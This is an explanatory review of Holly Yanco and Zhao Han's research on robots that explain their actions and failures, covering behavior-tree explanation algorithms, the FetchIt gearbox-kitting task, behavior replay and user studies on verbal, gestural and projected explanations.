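# Holly Yanco and Zhao Han's Work on Robots That Explain Their Behavior and Failures

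## What problem were Han and Yanco trying to solve?

A robot explanation is a statement or display that a robot uses to tell a person what it did or is doing, and why. Research on these explanations is part of human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave around each other. Holly Yanco worked in that field at the University of Massachusetts Lowell for about 25 years and founded its robot-testing laboratory, the NERVE Center, before she moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, as Heater reports in *Why This Robotics Pioneer is Sticking With Academia* (2025). Zhao Han completed his doctorate under her at Lowell in 2021, then went to the Colorado School of Mines as a postdoctoral fellow and later to Florida as an assistant professor, according to the University of South Florida's faculty page *Zhao Han*. Han and Yanco published their main joint papers on explanation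 from 2019 to 2023 and returned to the subject in *Reactive or Proactive?*, written with LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024).

### Movement without reasons

People who see a robot arm move toward a cup can guess that the cup is its target. Roboticists have done a lot of work on such signals, such as planning arm paths that make the target obvious early or having the robot repeat a movement to show that it cannot lift something. In *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019), Han, Norton, Jordan Allspaw and Yanco agree that these cues help people anticipate what a robot will do. But they argue that the cues don't explain why the robot acts as it does, and that people predict its behavior better when they know the reason.

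Their example is Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm, which cannot grasp a caddy (a carrying tray with a curved handle) because the caddy is too close to a wall. *Towards Mobile Multi-Task Manipulation in a Confined and Integrated Environment* (2020), by Han, Allspaw and colleagues, gives measurements that show how this happens. Fetch's arm reaches 114 cm, but only 83 cm with the gripper pointing down, as it must to grasp the caddy. Subtracting the 30 cm radius of the robot's base leaves about 53 cm. The table is 46 cm deep, and the base also has to keep some distance from it.

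To a bystander without these numbers, a failure caused by a short arm looks much like one caused by a broken motor or a camera that missed the caddy. The bystander therefore can't easily tell whether to push the caddy forward, call a technician or clear the camera's view. Even roboticists sometimes misjudge what their robot can do, as Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*. Han and Yanco designed an experiment around the same ambiguity for *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020). Viewers watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach, and nobody had told them about the robot's reach.

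### The gearbox kitting task

Much of the later work is set in the small arena of FetchIt!, a competition that Fetch Robotics organized at a robotics conference in Montreal in May 2019. Each team had 45 minutes to have one of the company's Fetch robots assemble kits of gearbox parts without human control.

One kit consists of two screws, a large gear, a small gear, a gearbox top and a gearbox bottom. The parts lie at different stations around a walled square about three meters on a side, with screws in a bin on one table, gearbox halves on another and gears on a third. The robot drives from station to station, picks up each part and drops it into the correct compartment of a caddy, which has one large compartment and two small ones. It also has to take the large gear to a lathe for machining and insert the gear's shaft through a hole only 1 cm wider than the shaft. Finally, the robot carries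 the full caddy to an inspection table, where a worker in a real factory would assemble the gearbox.

A complete caddy earned seven points and an incomplete one earned none. Han's team came second, but Georgia Tech, whose students won, reported that no other team scored. The Lowell group kept improving its software after the competition and then ran the whole task 20 times in a row. The robot delivered a correct kit in 13 runs. Han and colleagues trace the other seven failures to causes that few onlookers could have worked out. In two runs, a navigation error left the robot unable to detect the lathe's chuck, the clamp that holds the gear. In two more, the gear hit the back of the chuck, which the software treated as empty space because the camera could not see it. The robot also behaved oddly in successful runs, taking 29 to 150 seconds to plan a grasp for a screw as it tried one screw after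 another.

Such problems make the task useful for research on explanation, and Han and Norton recommended it as a test bed. Besides the unreachable object, they described two other problems that would commonly puzzle a bystander. The robot may pick up the wrong gearbox half because the halves look similar in height in noisy depth data. It may also put a part in the wrong caddy or, in a version that Han and Yanco used later, the wrong compartment. This happens when the robot stops slightly off its intended position and part of the caddy falls outside its camera's narrow field of view (54 degrees).

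When the caddy is out of reach, the planning software returns an error, so the robot can start an explanation by itself. But the software may register no error when a part is misrecognized or misplaced. A person then has to notice the problem and ask about it, and if the robot answers only from its own record of successes and failures, it could say that nothing went wrong. This seriously limits any system that relies only on such a record, and it is one reason the designers also wanted to keep the raw sensor data.

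### The 2019 blueprint

Han and Norton's paper is partly a literature survey and partly a design. It divides an explanation system into state summarization, data storage and querying, and a human interface.

State summarization turns the robot's states, taken live during a task or from storage afterwards, into descriptions at several levels of detail. Suppose a grasp fails because no combination of joint angles would bring the gripper to the object. The failure passes up through the program from "reach" to "grab" to "grasp the object", and the system has to choose the level that suits the listener. It would give an expert operator the planner's technical error message and tell a bystander "I could not reach the object." Developers can write these descriptions by hand or an algorithm can generate them, and the design uses the handwritten ones only when the algorithm has low confidence. The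 system then stores the summaries. In 2021, Han, Giger and colleagues implemented the handwritten form of this component with a method that derives explanations from the robot's own program.

The storage component links the summaries to the raw sensor data, so that a person who finds an answer not detailed enough can ask for more about the same moment. The volume of data makes storage difficult. One robot in the survey produced 0.1 gigabytes a minute, and five times that at peaks. The design puts raw data into MongoDB, a database that doesn't require tables to be defined in advance, and the summaries into a conventional relational database. When a query specifies a time range or level of detail, the storage component passes the matching summaries to the human interface. In *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay*, Han, Williams and Yanco (2022) built the MongoDB half. Their system records the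 messages that drive the robot's joints, wheels, speech and projected images, and plays them back later. They don't describe a relational database for summaries.

The human interface receives summaries from storage and questions from people, delivers the explanation, and sends follow-up questions back to state summarization. The robot starts its explanation with speech because speech catches attention. It gives the detail by projecting images onto the scene, since a person looking at a screen would have to work out which real object each picture stands for. Gestures only accompany the other channels. *Projection Mapping Implementation* (2020), by Han, Yanco and three colleagues, supplied the projection tool, which uses an off-the-shelf projector to light up the objects the robot has detected and mark in green the one it is about to handle. Han, Phillips and Yanco studied speech in *The Need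 for Verbal Robot Explanations*, an experiment with 366 participants on whether people need words when they can already see the robot's movements.

### How a behavior tree runs

The 2021 method depends on the behavior tree, a tree-shaped robot program whose inner nodes determine what runs next and whose end nodes perform actions or check conditions. Behavior trees come from the video game industry. By 2021, Boston Dynamics' Spot robot also used them for missions, and ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, used them for navigation, as Colledanchise and Natale note in *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021).

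Execution proceeds by ticks. A tick is a signal to run, which starts at the root and travels down the branches. Each node that receives a tick returns one of three statuses: running, success or failure. An end node's status reflects its own work, while an inner node derives its status from its children. Five kinds of node matter here:

- A **sequence node** ticks its children in order. It succeeds only if all of them succeed, and fails as soon as one fails.
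- A **fallback node** tries its children in order until one succeeds. It fails only if all of them fail.
- A **retry node** has a single child and runs it again after a failure, up to a set number of times.
- An **action node** runs a piece of code, such as an arm movement, and returns running until the code finishes.
- A **condition node** checks whether something is true, such as whether the gripper holds an object.

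(There is also a parallel node, which runs its children at the same time. The kitting examples do without it.)

A tree for picking up a screw needs only five nodes:

- Retry, up to three times
  - Sequence: pick screw
    - Action: detect screw
    - Action: grasp screw
    - Condition: is there a screw in the gripper?

The tick passes from the retry node through the sequence to "detect screw", which returns running while the software searches the camera data, so the sequence and the retry node return running too. Once detection succeeds, the sequence ticks "grasp screw", and the arm goes down and closes the gripper. Suppose the gripper closes without catching the screw. The action returns success because the movement finished, but the condition returns failure because the gripper is completely shut. The sequence therefore fails, and the retry node starts it again from "detect screw". If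 the attempts run out, the retry node returns failure.

The node above determines what happens next. If it is a fallback node whose other child is "ask a person for help", the robot will ask. The real screw-picking program in Han and colleagues has such a fallback. The program also drives the robot to the screw station, raises its torso, points the camera at the table and resets the arm after a failed pick.

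Han and colleagues changed the standard scheme in one way, by letting condition nodes return "running" as well as "success" or "failure." Condition nodes don't normally return "running" because a check in a video game takes almost no time. On a physical robot, however, checking whether a screw is reachable can require a slow search for an arm path that avoids every obstacle. With the change, the system can always identify which node is active.

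### Why a tree and not something else

The best-known alternative for describing a robot's task is the state machine, in which each state lists the state that follows each possible outcome. Han and colleagues object that these links force a programmer who adds a state to check every transition into and out of it, and that states can seldom be reused elsewhere. Their own trees illustrate the contrast fairly well, since more than half of the nodes in the screw-picking tree also appear in the tree for placing the screw.

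Petri nets, which pass tokens between states, are good at modeling processes that run at the same time, such as those in a team of soccer robots. The kitting task is mostly sequential, and the group thought ordinary programming tools could handle any concurrency.

In this setting, an ontology is a formal body of knowledge about objects and actions that a robot uses to infer the steps needed to carry out a loose instruction such as "put the cup left of the plate". One objection to this approach is that the leading systems use Prolog or Lisp, while most robot developers write C++ or Python. Another is that these systems take control of important details of the task away from developers.

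Readability is the argument for behavior trees that bears most directly on explanation. A behavior tree consists of named behaviors inside larger named behaviors, so less is lost in turning the program into sentences than with states and transitions or tokens. This is plausible, but the support for it is modest. Han and colleagues cite a user study in which people programmed robots with behavior trees and found them practical, but that doesn't show that people would understand a robot's explanation better. They also did not build the same explainer on a state machine to compare. They acknowledge that every behavior tree has an equivalent state machine, so the case for trees rests on convenience and legibility, and the alternatives could in principle do everything a tree can. A programmer may also nest a tree so deeply that an explanation drawn straight from it would be tiresome to hear.

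The 2022 replay paper gives a more practical reason for the same choice. A behavior under a single node has a clear beginning and end, so the programmer can start recording just before that node runs and stop just after.

### Transparency, trust and reliance

This research uses four terms that are easy to confuse. Transparency is the degree to which a person can tell what a robot is doing, why, and how well it can do it. Trust is a person's attitude toward a robot, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is a person's behavior toward the robot, such as leaving a task to it or taking the task over. Appropriate reliance is relying on the robot when it will perform well and not otherwise.

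People can rely on automation too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See (2004) call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject what it can do. In the kitting arena, misuse would be leaving Fetch to fill caddies while its camera confuses the gearbox halves. Disuse would be collecting every part by hand because the robot once failed to reach a caddy by the wall.

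Measuring trust and reliance takes care. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often count how often users follow an AI system's predictions and treat that count as evidence about both well-founded trust and appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a stricter standard for reliance on AI advice, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

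Han and Norton had a different goal in 2019. They wanted to make robots understandable so that people would trust them and accept them sooner. But a bystander could fully trust and accept a Fetch robot even if it keeps putting gearbox bottoms in the wrong compartment.

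## How does a robot build an explanation from a behavior tree?

Han and colleagues' 2021 method builds explanations from the robot's own program as the program runs. Software tracks which node of the behavior tree is running, moves up or down the tree from there depending on the question, and puts the names it finds into a sentence template. Every word of an answer therefore comes from a template or from a label a programmer gave to a node.

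### Framing the tree

In the kitting tree, the part that picks up a screw goes down to the eighth level. In outline, it looks like this:

- Fallback: go pick screw
  - Sequence: go pick screw
    - Retry
      - Action: move to screw station
    - Retry
      - Sequence (no name)
        - Sequence: detect screw
        - Fallback: pick screw
          - Sequence: pick screw
          - Action: reset arm before trying again
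  - Action: ask a person for help

Much of this tree would be clutter in an explanation. "Go pick screw" and "pick screw" each appear twice, because a fallback node and the sequence inside it have the same name. A robot that explained itself by moving up the tree one node at a time could say that it was picking a screw in order to pick a screw. The unnamed sequence exists only because a retry node can have just one child.

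Framing removes the clutter. It drops all decorator nodes, which have a single child and can change the status that child returns (retry nodes are one kind). It also drops inner nodes that have a child with the same name. The result is a framed tree with four levels of meaning:

- Goal: build a gearbox kit
  - Subgoal: go pick screw
    - Step: move to screw station
    - Step: detect screw
      - Actions: raise the torso, look at the table, run the detector
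    - Step: pick screw
      - Actions: work out a grasp, reach, check the grasp, pull the arm back, and a few others

A step can contain further steps, or it can be a single action, such as driving to the screw station. Framing still depends on the programmer, because the software recognizes a subgoal only if the programmer has marked it with a subtree node, which does nothing except pass the tick to its one child. The software also recognizes duplicates only if their names match exactly.

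### Answering five questions

Han and colleagues based their questions on psychological research that found people look for causes in explanations. Someone who asks "Why are you doing this?" wants the reason for the robot's current action. The subgoal and the goal are reasons further up the tree. Answering a "how" question means moving down the tree, from a purpose to the steps that serve it.

The table shows the robot's answers as it inserts the large gear into the lathe's chuck. The node running at that moment scans the surroundings so the arm won't hit anything.

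| Question | How the software finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | It takes the label of the running node. | "I scan scene for collision avoidance." |
| Why are you doing this? | It climbs to the nearest named ancestor with a different name, ignoring decorators. | "I scan scene for collision avoidance in order to insert large gear." |
| What is your subgoal? | It climbs to the nearest subtree node. | "My subgoal is to go insert large gear." |
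| What is your goal? | It reads the name of the root node. | "My goal is to build a gearbox kit." |
| How do you achieve your subgoal? | It searches down from the subgoal and takes the first suitable name on each branch. | A list of three steps: move to see the chuck, detect the chuck, insert the gear |

The label in the first row is the node's name, or its ID if it has no name. The ID identifies the type of behavior. Programmers add names when they use the same type more than once. For example, the screw-picking tree contains three "reach" nodes with different names.

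The rule for "why" does most of the work of framing. When the robot is driving to the lathe, the node directly above the drive is a retry node. The software skips it and reaches the subgoal, so the robot says that it moves to see the chuck in order to go insert the large gear. (The loop in the paper's printed pseudocode would climb past named nodes too, but the paper's description and its worked examples follow the rule in the table.)

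To answer a "how" question, the robot goes no deeper down a branch once it finds a name there, which keeps the list short. When asked how it achieves its overall goal in the demonstration tree, the robot lists inserting the large gear, picking a screw and placing a screw, but leaves out the gearbox halves and the small gear.

In the released code, documented in uml-robotics' *Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees (BTs)*, a user sends the robot one of the questions as typed text. The group did not work on speech recognition, language understanding or grammar. Han and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the questions by analysis and did not check with users whether people would ask them. Researchers have since compiled a dataset of user questions for this purpose in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025).

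### Explaining a failure

A separate algorithm answers questions about whether anything went wrong, what it was and how the robot handled it. It relies on the two kinds of node that programmers use to deal with failures, fallback nodes and retry nodes:

1. Start at the running node and climb toward the current subgoal.
2. Look for a fallback node whose first child has failed, or a retry node that is past its first try.
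3. Search downward from that node for an action or condition that returned failure.
4. Put the names into a template, which for a fallback node has the form "I could not X because Y failed."

If the fallback node is under a retry node that has started again, the robot also reports the retry. If the climb finds neither kind of failure, the robot answers, "Nothing went wrong."

The robot can explain the same failure differently depending on when a person asks. Suppose the robot is inserting the large gear and the action "look at chuck" fails. The sequence that contains it fails too, and the fallback node above runs its alternative, which pulls the arm back. A person who asks during that movement will hear "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed." The retry node then starts the insertion again. If "look at chuck" fails a second time and the person asks then, the robot says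 "I am retrying for attempt 1 to go insert large gear" before giving the same explanation. The software counts retries, so "attempt 1" means the second try, which a bystander would probably misunderstand.

The robot explains other failures in similar sentences. If it can't raise its torso, it reports that it could not detect the chuck because "lift torso" failed. If it keeps driving around for a long time and somebody asks why, it answers that "move to see chuck" failed and that it is trying again.

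The robot's answer can also depend on when someone asks, which Han and colleagues don't discuss. As printed, the algorithm climbs no higher in the tree than the current subgoal. A robot might fail to pick up a screw, ask a person for help and go on to the gears. If someone then asked what went wrong, the algorithm would search only the part of the tree that deals with gears. The robot would answer that nothing went wrong, even though its software had registered the earlier failure.

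### Adding a requested behavior

The method also lets a person request an action with a question such as "Can you insert large gear?" The software can't simply copy the matching node to a new place in the tree, because actions pass data to each other. For instance, inserting the gear requires the position of the chuck, which a different step detects.

The algorithm therefore lists the data the requested behavior needs and checks whether any action inside that behavior produces it. If any data is missing, the algorithm climbs the tree until it reaches a node whose branch produces all of it. In this example, it stops at the unnamed sequence that contains both "detect chuck" and "insert large gear" and adds that whole sequence after the current subgoal.

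This handles the data but not the physical situation. The unnamed sequence doesn't include the drive to the lathe, which is a separate step beside it, so if the robot is at the screw station when the request comes, it would apparently start looking for the chuck there. The algorithm also doesn't check that the gripper is holding a gear.

### The taxi example

All of this requires a behavior tree, which many robots don't have. For their other case study, Han and colleagues derived a tree from a computed policy, a rule that gives the best action in every situation. In it, a simulated taxi on a grid has to pick up and drop off a passenger. It loses points for tolls and earns many for the delivery. A standard algorithm called value iteration computed the best policy.

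The software then recorded the taxi's actions and grouped them. For example, when the taxi switched from driving to picking up the passenger, the software collected the moves up to that point in a sequence called "navigate to passenger". People supplied the goal and the subgoals, so the process was only partly automatic. The resulting tree describes one trip on one map, with three moves to the right, three up and one to the left, then the pickup, and then the same route in reverse.

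The question-answering rules work on this tree without changes. When asked why it is moving right, the taxi answers, "I move right in order to navigate to passenger." But an observer would more likely want to know why the taxi takes a detour. It does so because a toll costs more than three extra moves. The algorithm used those costs to compute the policy, but the tree doesn't contain them.

Han and colleagues suggest handling such cases by displaying two trees side by side, one with the taxi's route and one with the route the person expected, and highlighting the actions that differ. This would show where the taxi departed from the expected route, but it wouldn't explain the cost of the toll, and somebody would first have to give the software the expected route.

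### Where the answers fall short

Han and colleagues evaluated the algorithms through these case studies, giving the algorithms' answers for selected nodes in the kitting and taxi trees. The case studies show that the rules work on two quite different tasks, but they provide no evidence that the answers help anyone. Han and colleagues wrote that they still needed a study with people who aren't robot experts.

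One of the weaknesses apparent without a study is that the robot names the failed node but not the physical cause. "Move to see chuck failed" could mean that a box is blocking the way or that the robot has lost track of its position, and a bystander could fix only the first problem. The group proposed supplementing the explanation with camera results or planned arm paths, shown on a screen or by projection. They also pointed to planning software that passes reasons upward, such as a collision that ruled out an arm movement. With such information, the robot could say what was in the way.

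The clarity of an explanation depends on the programmer's labels. If the gripper closes on nothing, the robot says "I could not go pick screw because check if grasped failed", which makes sense mainly to someone who has seen the program. Labels can also make an answer nearly circular, as when the taxi explains its last action by saying "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." The software allows this because the two names differ by the word "go".

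The most serious weakness is that the robot can't explain mistakes it hasn't detected, such as putting a screw in the wrong compartment of the caddy. Every node returns success, so the failure algorithm finds nothing to report and the robot would answer "Nothing went wrong." Han and colleagues don't work through this case, but it follows directly from their algorithm. The wrong answer does real harm, since a worker who had correctly suspected a mistake might stop looking for it. A programmer could add a condition node that checks the compartment, but such checks only catch mistakes that the programmer thought of and that the camera can see. The group's later work on replay instead shows people what the robot did, so that they can find the mistake themselves.

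### Language models

A template can answer only the questions its designers planned for. *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024), which Yanco co-wrote, removes this restriction by using a large language model. The system gives the model a text version of the tree, the tree's current state and a list of any violated assumptions, so people can ask about the tree in their own words. The assumptions come from checks like those LeMasurier and colleagues added to behavior trees in *Reactive or Proactive?* so that a robot could explain some failures before they happened.

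In *Templated vs. Generative*, LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues (2024) ran a user study comparing templated explanations with more flexible ones generated by a language model. Participants found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy, according to Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*. The finding applies to the language models of 2024, and newer ones may well write clearer explanations. But a clearer explanation can still be wrong, because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in what the robot did, whereas a template can only repeat what is in the tree.

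### Counterfactual answers

When a person asks Han and colleagues' robot why it is doing something, the answer refers to a single node further up the tree. The robot can't explain why it did *not* do something, or why it chose one action over another. Love and colleagues' own method answers questions of the form "Why A and not B?" with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for B to happen.

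They first convert the tree into a causal model, a network that shows which variables influence which others. Each node has one variable for whether it ran and another for the status it returned. In a sequence, for example, whether a node runs depends on whether the node before it succeeded. Developers add the facts about the world that each node reads or changes, and how those facts affect one another. To answer a question, the software changes one variable at a time, recalculates the rest and keeps each change that would have led to B. If no single change is enough, it tries two at once.

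Their main example is a robot that shows a person a sequence of symbols to remember. A caregiver asks why the robot ended the exercise and didn't repeat the sequence. The answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. The caregiver can then check the robot's estimate of the person's frustration, which may be wrong. Similarly, an answer such as "because the part was a gearbox top" could reveal that Fetch had misidentified a part, if the developers had included the identification among the variables.

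To test the method, Love and colleagues ran simulations in pairs that differed in one starting variable, such as the person's memory, and asked why the robot's behavior had changed. The explanations included the variable that differed in all 687 comparisons with randomly generated trees and all 196 with the memory exercise. Answers for the memory exercise took about half a second on average.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The software searches the same error-free model that produced the behavior, so it will eventually try reversing the change the testers made. A test also counts as a success if the right variable appears anywhere in the list of explanations, and for the memory exercise that list averaged about ten entries and had as many as 37.

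Two language models received the same information in a single prompt and identified the variable in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The lowest score came from a prompt that allowed only one reason. Both were small models that ran on one computer, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. In 188 of 190 explanations generated with the simpler prompt, the smaller model cited variables that did not exist.

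Love and colleagues have not tested their explanations on people either. Their method assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which isn't true of a robot with noisy sensors and a gripper that sometimes slips. The method also doesn't yet support decorators, so it couldn't handle the retry nodes in the kitting trees.

They suggest using the causal model to find the reasons, and a language model only to translate a person's question into a formal query and the result back into ordinary language. *HEXAR* (2026) describes a broader combination, in which different parts of a robot have different explainers, such as language models or causal models, and a selector chooses the most suitable one.

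## What did the experiments find about explaining failures?

Han and Yanco ran two large online experiments on what people want from a robot's explanation and which explanation methods are effective. In one, a robot fails to hand over a cup. In the other, a robot explains its earlier actions after the scene has changed. Neither experiment used sentences generated from a behavior tree, so they did not directly test the 2021 method.

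### A cup just out of reach

For *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021) showed 366 people a video of Baxter, a large two-armed industrial robot with a screen for a face. The robot fails to hand over a cup because the cup is slightly out of its reach, which the viewers didn't know.

Each viewer saw one of six reactions. The robot turned its head to the cup, turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm toward the cup, or did neither, each with or without a headshake. The robot never spoke. Looking and pointing were non-verbal cues, movements meant to show what the robot intends or cannot do.

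Viewers in all six conditions agreed that the robot should explain its behavior. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, a master's thesis that partly repeats the experiment, Ngo (2024) notes that the cues made some difference to how strange the robot seemed. Viewers found the robot's behavior more unexpected when it did nothing. Ratings were about neutral when it looked at the cup, with or without pointing, and adding a headshake made any of the reactions more unexpected.

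About half of the viewers wanted the robot to explain itself at the moment something unexpected happened, and 18% wanted the explanation beforehand. Viewers preferred a concise summary and thought the robot should answer only a few follow-up questions. They wanted it to get their attention before explaining. About half thought it should say what a person would say in its place.

The viewers' wish for few follow-up questions is in slight tension with the 2019 blueprint, much of which was about letting people ask for more detail, down to the raw sensor data. But the viewers were members of the public watching a simple failure, and a technician who had to repair the robot might want much more.

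Fifteen months later, Han, Phillips and Yanco repeated the experiment with another 366 people, and all the main conclusions held. The findings are therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. The second experiment couldn't show whether they apply to other robots and tasks, or to people who are in the room and need the cup.

A bigger mismatch between the experiment and its title is that no viewer heard a verbal explanation. People said they would want one, which is an easy thing to say after watching a robot fail for no visible reason, but the experiment didn't measure whether an explanation would have made them less confused.

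### Why people wanted an explanation

Han and Yanco also asked viewers why they wanted the robot to explain, and analyzed the written answers in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*. The paper reports 372 valid participants, aged 18 to 74, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of these, 353 answered the question.

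The researchers gave each answer up to four labels. An independent coder then labeled a random 10% of the answers. Once the researchers had merged labels with similar meanings, the agreement between the coders was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The most common reasons, as shares of all 372 participants, were:

- The failure didn't match what they expected (26.3%).
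- They wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, do it correctly or be capable of it (22%).
- They wanted to understand the robot better (14.3%).
- They wanted to fix the robot or get someone to fix it (11.6%).
- They wanted to correct their own behavior so that the robot would work (5.6%).

These shares probably understate how many people would agree with each reason, because people answering an open question write only what occurs to them. Han and Yanco make the same point about the rarer reasons, such as understanding how the robot makes decisions. Still, few people mentioned something they would do with the explanation, at most 17% across the last two groups.

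The answers also show that viewers took the robot's headshake as disobedience, though the researchers intended it to suggest that the robot couldn't reach the cup. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, viewers wanted to know why it had disobeyed. When it kept moving its arm toward the cup, they wanted to know what the movement was for.

Unmet expectations came up about 20 times in each of the conditions where the robot did nothing, and about as often when it looked at the cup and shook its head. They came up about 10 times in each of the other three conditions. But people who saw the robot point with its arm were more likely to want the explanation so they could fix the robot or check its ability. They apparently mistook a cue about distance for a sign of a fault. These differences are only suggestive, because each condition had roughly 60 people and there was no statistical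 test of them.

A short sentence such as "I can't reach the cup" would rule out both disobedience and a broken arm. Speech could therefore prevent a specific misunderstanding, which is a better argument for it than the general wish for an explanation.

### In the same room as the robot

Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, did let people hear a robot explain its failures. Their 24 participants stood across a table from a Fetch robot that was putting blocks into a tray. The robot placed two blocks correctly and then failed in one of four ways:

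- The block was too far away.
- The block was too wide for the gripper.
- The block slipped out of the gripper.
- The robot "saw" a block where there was none and grasped at the empty table.

The robot then turned its head to the spot. In one condition it did nothing more, and in the others it also moved its arm, projected an image onto the table or spoke. When the block was too far away, for example, it projected a red arc at the limit of its reach or said, "My arm cannot reach the block." Each participant went through four trials, with each type of failure and each type of explanation appearing once.

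After each trial, participants rated whether a person who did the same thing should explain it in the same way. On this seven-point scale, speech scored at least two points higher than looking, arm movement or projection. Projection did no better than the gestures. At the end, participants said they wanted robots to announce failures out loud and leaned slightly against non-verbal explanations.

Nineteen of the 24 participants wanted an explanation whenever something unexpected happened, a much larger share than in the online experiment. Only one wanted an explanation beforehand. Three quarters thought the robot should get their attention with a louder voice or a sound.

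Ngo and colleagues conclude that people prefer speech, and the closing questionnaire supports this. The large gap in the ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratings measure how much the explanations resembled human ones, not how well people understood the failure.

They also conclude that online and in-person experiments give consistent results. The answers about timing and attention do agree. But the main comparison relies on finding no difference between looking and looking with an arm movement, and a study this small could easily miss one. In the thesis, Ngo estimates that detecting a small difference in unexpectedness would have required about 108 participants. The robot never shook its head or stood idle after a failure, so the study didn't retest the finding about disobedience.

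Some of the published results depend on how strictly the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. The conference paper reports that an imaginary block surprised people more than a block that was too far away or too wide. In the thesis, which uses a stricter correction, those differences are no longer significant, but speech's advantage in ratings of human likeness is.

The thesis adds questions about trust, and Ngo concludes from the answers that participants found the robot trustworthy. Participants answered these questions only once, after seeing all four types of explanation, so the answers can't show whether any one type raised trust. One statement was "The robot's movements affect how much I trust it", which someone who distrusted the robot could also agree with.

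The researchers wrote the spoken explanations in advance. When the robot grasped at the imaginary block, it said, "My camera is not working." A real robot in that situation would detect only that its gripper had closed on nothing, and its software would have to determine the cause.

### Explanations when nothing goes wrong

Because everyone in the cup experiment saw a failure, it couldn't show whether people want robots to explain themselves in general or only when something goes wrong. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), a preregistered study with 186 participants and 16 videos, covers a wider range of situations.

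The videos listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) show seven types of situation: the robot succeeds, makes an error, is unable to do something, is uncertain, acts inefficiently, breaks a social norm or meets unforeseen circumstances. In one video, which closely resembles the cup experiment, a robot can't grasp an object because of its height. After watching, participants indicated whether and how the robot should communicate. The options included explaining why it had acted as it did, apologizing and asking for help.

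Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot acted normally and succeeded. The other responses suited far fewer situations. Wachowiak and colleagues also found no significant correlations between people's preferences and traits such as their general attitude toward robots.

The study supports the main finding of the cup experiment but also limits it. People want to hear why a robot failed, hesitated or took an odd route, but they don't want it to explain every successful grasp. Like the cup experiment, the study measured participants' preferences after they watched short videos.

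### Choosing what to mention

Since people prefer short explanations, the robot has to leave things out. In *Causal Robot Communication Inspired by Observational Learning Insights* (2022), Han, Kim and colleagues propose that the robot mention only causal actions, those that directly bring about the outcome.

Han and colleagues take the idea from psychological research on imitation. In one study they cite, infants who watched a sequence of actions copied an earlier action only if the next one depended on it. But other studies found that people also copy unnecessary steps, apparently because they believe the task is supposed to be done that way. Han's team builds on the selective kind of imitation. If people naturally pick out the actions that matter, a robot can save them the effort by naming only those.

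For a robot that picks up a part, the causal action is the grasp. The robot doesn't mention scanning the table, moving its arm above the part or pulling the arm back. It speaks just before it lowers its gripper, starting with "Ok" to get the listener's attention.

The rule is sensible but doesn't always identify the cause a person wants to know. If a robot puts a part in the wrong compartment because its camera saw only half of the caddy, the causal action is letting go of the part. Naming that action tells a person what the robot did and where, but not why it chose that compartment. Han and colleagues also don't compare a robot that follows the rule with one that describes every step, so the benefit of leaving steps out remains an assumption.

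### Replaying the past

They used the rule in the experiment reported in *Communicating Missing Causal Information to Explain a Robot's Past Behavior* (Han and Yanco, 2023). Missing causal information is what a person needs to know to understand a past action but can no longer see in the scene. Suppose a robot mistakes a scrap of wood for a gearbox bottom and puts it in a kit. By the time somebody finds the scrap there, the spot on the table where the robot picked it up is empty or holds another object.

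Since the robot doesn't know that it made a mistake, it replays what it did and leaves the person to find the error.

The replay system that Han and colleagues describe must synchronize the arm, voice and projector, which receive commands over separate channels. The software therefore puts all the recorded channels on a common clock and resends each message at the right moment.

Replayed arm movements are more accurate than replayed driving. The system records the arm's commands as positions to reach but the wheels' commands as speeds, so small driving errors add up and the robot ends up a few centimeters from where it originally stopped. If it then replays putting a part into the caddy, its gripper may hover over the wrong compartment, which is a serious flaw when the replay is supposed to show which compartment the robot used. Han and colleagues suggest recording intermediate positions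 for the drive as well.

The replayed commands also go straight to the robot's motor controllers and bypass the software that plans around obstacles. Replay is meant to explain actions in a scene that has changed, so the arm may hit something that wasn't there before, a risk they don't discuss.

### Three things to work out

The experiment's 665 participants watched videos of a Fetch robot explaining three events from the kitting task. Depending on the condition, the robot physically repeated its movements, spoke, projected images or combined these.

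| Event | What participants had to infer | What the robot said | What it projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picked up a piece of wood that it took for a gearbox bottom | Where the object had been | "I picked up a gearbox bottom from here" | A green area marking the object |
| It drove around something on the floor | Why it took a detour | There had been something on the floor, ahead and to its left | Yellow marks for the obstacle and purple arrows for the path |
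| It put a gearbox bottom in the wrong part of the caddy | Which compartment it had used | "I placed the gearbox bottom into the near right section of the caddy" | A white block in that compartment |

Participants reported whether they could make each inference and how confident they were, and the researchers also compared how quickly participants made the inferences. Combining physical replay, speech and projection worked best overall and helped with all three inferences. It is also the slowest and most elaborate option, so how well people did with simpler options matters too.

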